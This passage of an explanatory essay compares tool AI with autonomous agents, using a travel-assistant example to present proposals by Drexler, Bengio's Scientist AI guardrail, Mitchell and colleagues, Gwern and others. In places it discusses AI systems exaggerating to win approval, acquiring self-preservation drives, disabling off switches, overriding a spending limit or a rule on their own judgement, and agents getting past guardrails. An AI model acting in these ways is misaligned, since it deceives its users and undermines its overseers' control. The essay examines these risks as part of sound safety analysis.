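| "90 per cent" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.9 |
| "Certain" | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 | 0.9 |

Developers who train the adviser to raise the number in the middle column reward it for exaggerating. If they score it by the last column instead, exaggerating gains nothing, because the score no longer depends on whether she follows the advice. Drexler warns that competition may undo this, because companies that earn money when people like their advice have a reason to make it appealing.

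### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would go further and separate prediction from the pursuit of goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate how likely something is. Scientists could use it in research. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the harm a proposed action might cause and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

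In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) raise two concerns about how language models are trained today. The models learn from text written by people, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which can teach them to influence people. The paper sets out how training could avoid both problems.

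The system's Predictor, which estimates probabilities, would learn from data that separates facts from claims. If a passenger writes that the night train is always punctual, the data records only that the passenger wrote this. The Predictor has to infer whether the train is punctual by finding the best explanation of all the evidence.

Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects. Suppose the system announces that the night train will sell out by ten, and the train sells out because travellers rush to book. If developers later rewarded the system for being right, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so it is never rewarded this way. It can still predict the effects of its announcement, as it can predict other things about the world.

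The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. For a probability of harm p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the guardrail blocks the action when

log(odds of harm if it acts) − log(odds of harm if it does nothing) > α

where people set the limit α. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system does nothing and 2 per cent if it acts. The difference is about 3.0, so a limit of 2 blocks the action. If acting carried a risk of only 0.5 per cent, the difference would be 1.6 and the action could go ahead.

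Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem is reassuring only to the extent that two of their arguments hold: that R is tiny because a disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards this pattern.

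Even a perfect Predictor would leave some of the choice to others. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that predicting what might happen doesn't determine what to do when goals conflict. A Predictor could forecast that the train would be slower but more reliable than the flight. The traveller, or whoever wrote the rules for using the predictions, would still have to decide how to weigh reliability against speed.

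### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face draw the line elsewhere. They argue that the risks to people increase as people hand more control to a system. They rank systems by how much a model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between branches, calls tools, or decides whether to continue. They oppose agents at the highest level, where the model can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

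One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared data from different warning systems and found that there was no attack. A system with authority to retaliate might not have made that check.

The table shows where each proposal would put the limit for the travelling assistant.

| Proposal | What the machine may do | What people decide |
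|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Compare journeys and display the best | Whether to book one |
| Drexler's services | Search, estimate delays or buy a ticket, as separate tasks | The broad aims that these tasks serve |
| Scientist AI | Estimate each journey's chance of arriving in time | How much each outcome is worth |
| Mitchell and colleagues' limit | Plan and book within fixed limits | What those limits are |

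### Will agents displace tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that safer tools won't help much, because people will abandon them for agents. For example, people would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions and drive themselves.

Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the system down. Suppose an assistant takes one minute to find a journey and its owner takes nine to answer. Making the assistant ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 9.1, while removing the approval step cuts it to one. The faster AI becomes, the more its users gain by removing that step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, observed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most software already acts without approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix.

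Drexler accepts this for decisions where speed is critical, such as missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions rarely need an answer within seconds, and an AI that could make them well could also offer people a good set of options. The traveller can take her time deciding whether to attend the meeting, then leave the assistant to deal with cancellations while she sleeps.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the latest moment the traveller can leave home and still catch her train, within a range of 1,000 seconds. It needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen examples to get within a second or so. If it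 can choose which moment to ask about, it can halve the range each time and needs only ten examples.

This is a real advantage, but it doesn't require much freedom to act in the world. A system can choose which example to study next without being able to spend someone's money. Drexler also separates the process that develops a system from the system people use, so a service could learn by trial and error and still perform only a narrow task. Gwern's example of AlphaGo fits this description, because it became superhuman by playing against itself but learned only to play the board game Go.

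Gwern was largely right about what companies would sell. The assistants that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released in autumn 2026 can all act unprompted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes the move towards agents to business sense and user demand. Karnofsky had thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of general AI. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisits that forecast.

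The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models learned much of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to Karnofsky's view than to Gwern's. But Gwern later noted that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, could imitate agents well. A system that only predicts text can therefore act like an agent if someone lets its output control something. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want to change how the Predictor learns.

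Karnofsky argued that anyone reckless enough to race to build agents for power would probably also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy is security measures that stop them. That may be true, but it implies that having a good tool wouldn't be enough.

### How much has a tool already chosen?

Suppose the travel tool considers 384 possible journeys and shows its user three. Going from 384 journeys to three is equivalent to halving the options seven times, while choosing one of the three is equivalent to fewer than two halvings. The tool therefore does most of the narrowing, and the user won't know if it discarded the best journey.

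Yudkowsky raised this problem for much more capable tools. Even a route planner can't examine every route, so its suggestion depends on how it searches as well as how it scores routes. The search method would matter far more in an AI that planned medical research or a business. The AI would also need a model of what its user wants and a way of explaining the plan, and designers could get either wrong.

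Karnofsky answers that a tool's user can change the settings, ask for other options and see how the tool scored them, and that the tool has no reason to mislead anyone. These checks work well for planning journeys, because the traveller can see when a route is too long or too expensive. They work less well when nobody can judge the answer. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer. People may not even be able to tell whether the protein would fold into the right shape. If they follow the recommendation anyway, the tool has in effect made the decision.

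*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can find may involve using the tool as an agent. The traveller's tool might correctly report that her best chance of reaching the meeting is to give it her bank card and let it rebook her overnight if anything else goes wrong. The tool hasn't deceived her or exceeded its role by reporting this, and she can refuse, but if she accepts, it becomes an agent.

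### Do people check what they approve?

People check a tool less as they come to trust it. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. After that, people mostly just prepared openings before the game.

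A chess program has the same goal as its user, to win, so the user has little to add once the program plays better. But the traveller has information that her assistant may lack, such as that she sleeps badly on trains. Drexler argues that human oversight is valuable because finding out what people want is part of the task. So people may do better to review a plan's purpose and consequences than to check its calculations.

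People who use a system also have to know when to take over from it. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they had to do so. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent often let it proceed without approval.

A second AI could share the work of checking an agent's actions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that a Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent, however its developers had built it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The paper still recommends independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor. An AI guardrail's checking would not lapse from boredom, as a person's can, but a mistake in the guardrail could affect every agent it guards.

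### Joining the parts together

Karnofsky's argument for tools relies on programmers being able to separate the code that finds the best action from the code that carries it out. For the same reason, they can easily join the two. A programmer could turn a journey planner into an agent by sending its top result to a booking service instead of a screen.

Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that depend on one another may start to behave like an agent even if nobody intended it. For example, a company might connect a service that proposes advertisements to one that measures sales and one that moves money towards whatever sells. Each has a narrow task, but together they pursue revenue and change their methods when something gets in the way.

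Scientist AI has a similar gap. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow ordinary code to act on the Predictor's answers, as long as people can audit that code and the guardrail controls it. Their safety argument covers only the Predictor, not agents that people build on top of it, several Predictors working together, misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data.

*llms as a planning overhang* raises the concern that good planning tools will make later agents dangerous sooner, because those agents could use the tools immediately. It suggests that researchers might do better to speed up work on agents and slow work on planning tools. This suggestion follows only if dangerous agents are coming anyway and the tools do little to protect people from them. Drexler, by contrast, expects capable services to help people understand and contain the agents that follow.

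### When rules and operators fail

Building a system that does not choose its own actions also has drawbacks. If the airline cancels the traveller's flight while she is asleep, a tool can only display the night train on a screen, where she will not see it.

A rule can also do harm. Suppose an assistant must always book the earliest transport that arrives before its owner's meeting. One night of freezing rain, the earliest option is a coach over a mountain pass, and the police have warned people not to travel. The rule's writer didn't foresee this situation, so the assistant books the coach. A goal-driven assistant that also gives weight to its owner's safety could decide not to book the journey and tell her why.

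People make mistakes too. Gwern points out that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that having a pilot watch over the autopilot makes flying safer overall. Accident records can't settle this, because they don't include the accidents that pilots prevented. Gwern also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated trading went wrong faster than people could find the problem and stop it. That example supports both sides, since the people were too slow to help and the machine did great damage without any goals of its own.

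But an assistant that can set aside its instructions because of tonight's weather might also set aside a spending limit when it shouldn't. Designers can reduce this risk by treating the two kinds of instruction differently. Sifakis distinguishes goals that an agent pursues until it achieves them or gives them up, such as reaching a city, from goals it must respect at all times, such as avoiding collisions. The assistant could then be allowed to abandon the journey but not to exceed the spending limit.

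### Degrees of autonomy

Most designers can choose something between a tool and a fully autonomous agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to the cancelled flight.

| Level | User's role | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up trains when she tells it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans the journey with her, and either can take over a step |
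| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning, but asks whether she minds travelling overnight |
| 4 | Approver | Arranges everything, but asks before spending more than 150 euros |
| 5 | Observer | Arranges everything, while she can watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very capable model can run at level 1 and a poor one at level 5. The level can also change over time. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* reports that users typically prefer a system that takes little initiative at first and more as they get to know it, which resembles Karnofsky's plan to drop reviews one by one. But familiarity isn't the same as evidence of reliability, because an owner may relax when nothing has gone wrong yet, even if the assistant has never faced a difficult case.

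These levels describe how closely a person supervises the agent, not who sets its goals, so an assistant at level 5 might still have only executive autonomy. Sifakis measures autonomy differently, by the range of goals an agent can pursue, so a car that only keeps to its lane has little autonomy even if nobody is watching it.

One attractive compromise is for people to choose the goals and let the machine choose how to achieve them, because people know what they want and the machine may be better at working out how to get it. Designers also need to restrict the means, since the machine could choose harmful ones, such as cancelling a colleague's booking or disabling an off switch.

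### How much of this has anyone tested?

Fixed workflows, in which code sets the order of the steps, offer a practical way to compare systems with more and less choice. Xia and colleagues (2024) built one called Agentless to repair faulty software. It always locates the code that is probably at fault, writes several possible repairs, and uses tests to help select one. The language model does the difficult work at each stage but can't decide what to do next. Agentless fixed 96 of 300 problems in a standard test, at an average cost of 70 cents each. It fixed more than any of the open-source agents they compared it with, and cost less than many of them.

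The result shows that giving a model more control doesn't always improve its work. But the systems didn't all use the same language model, and newer models are much better at directing long tasks, so the ranking may have changed. The test also counted successful repairs, not harmful actions. To compare safety, researchers would have to give both designs the same model, tools and tasks, including tasks that nobody had planned for, and count harmful actions as well as successes.

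Scientist AI has not reached that stage in either paper by Bengio and colleagues. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, and the 2026 paper gives a mathematical argument but no experiment. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also leaves adversarial questions to future work, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail would hold against an agent that searches for harmful actions the Predictor wrongly rates as safe.
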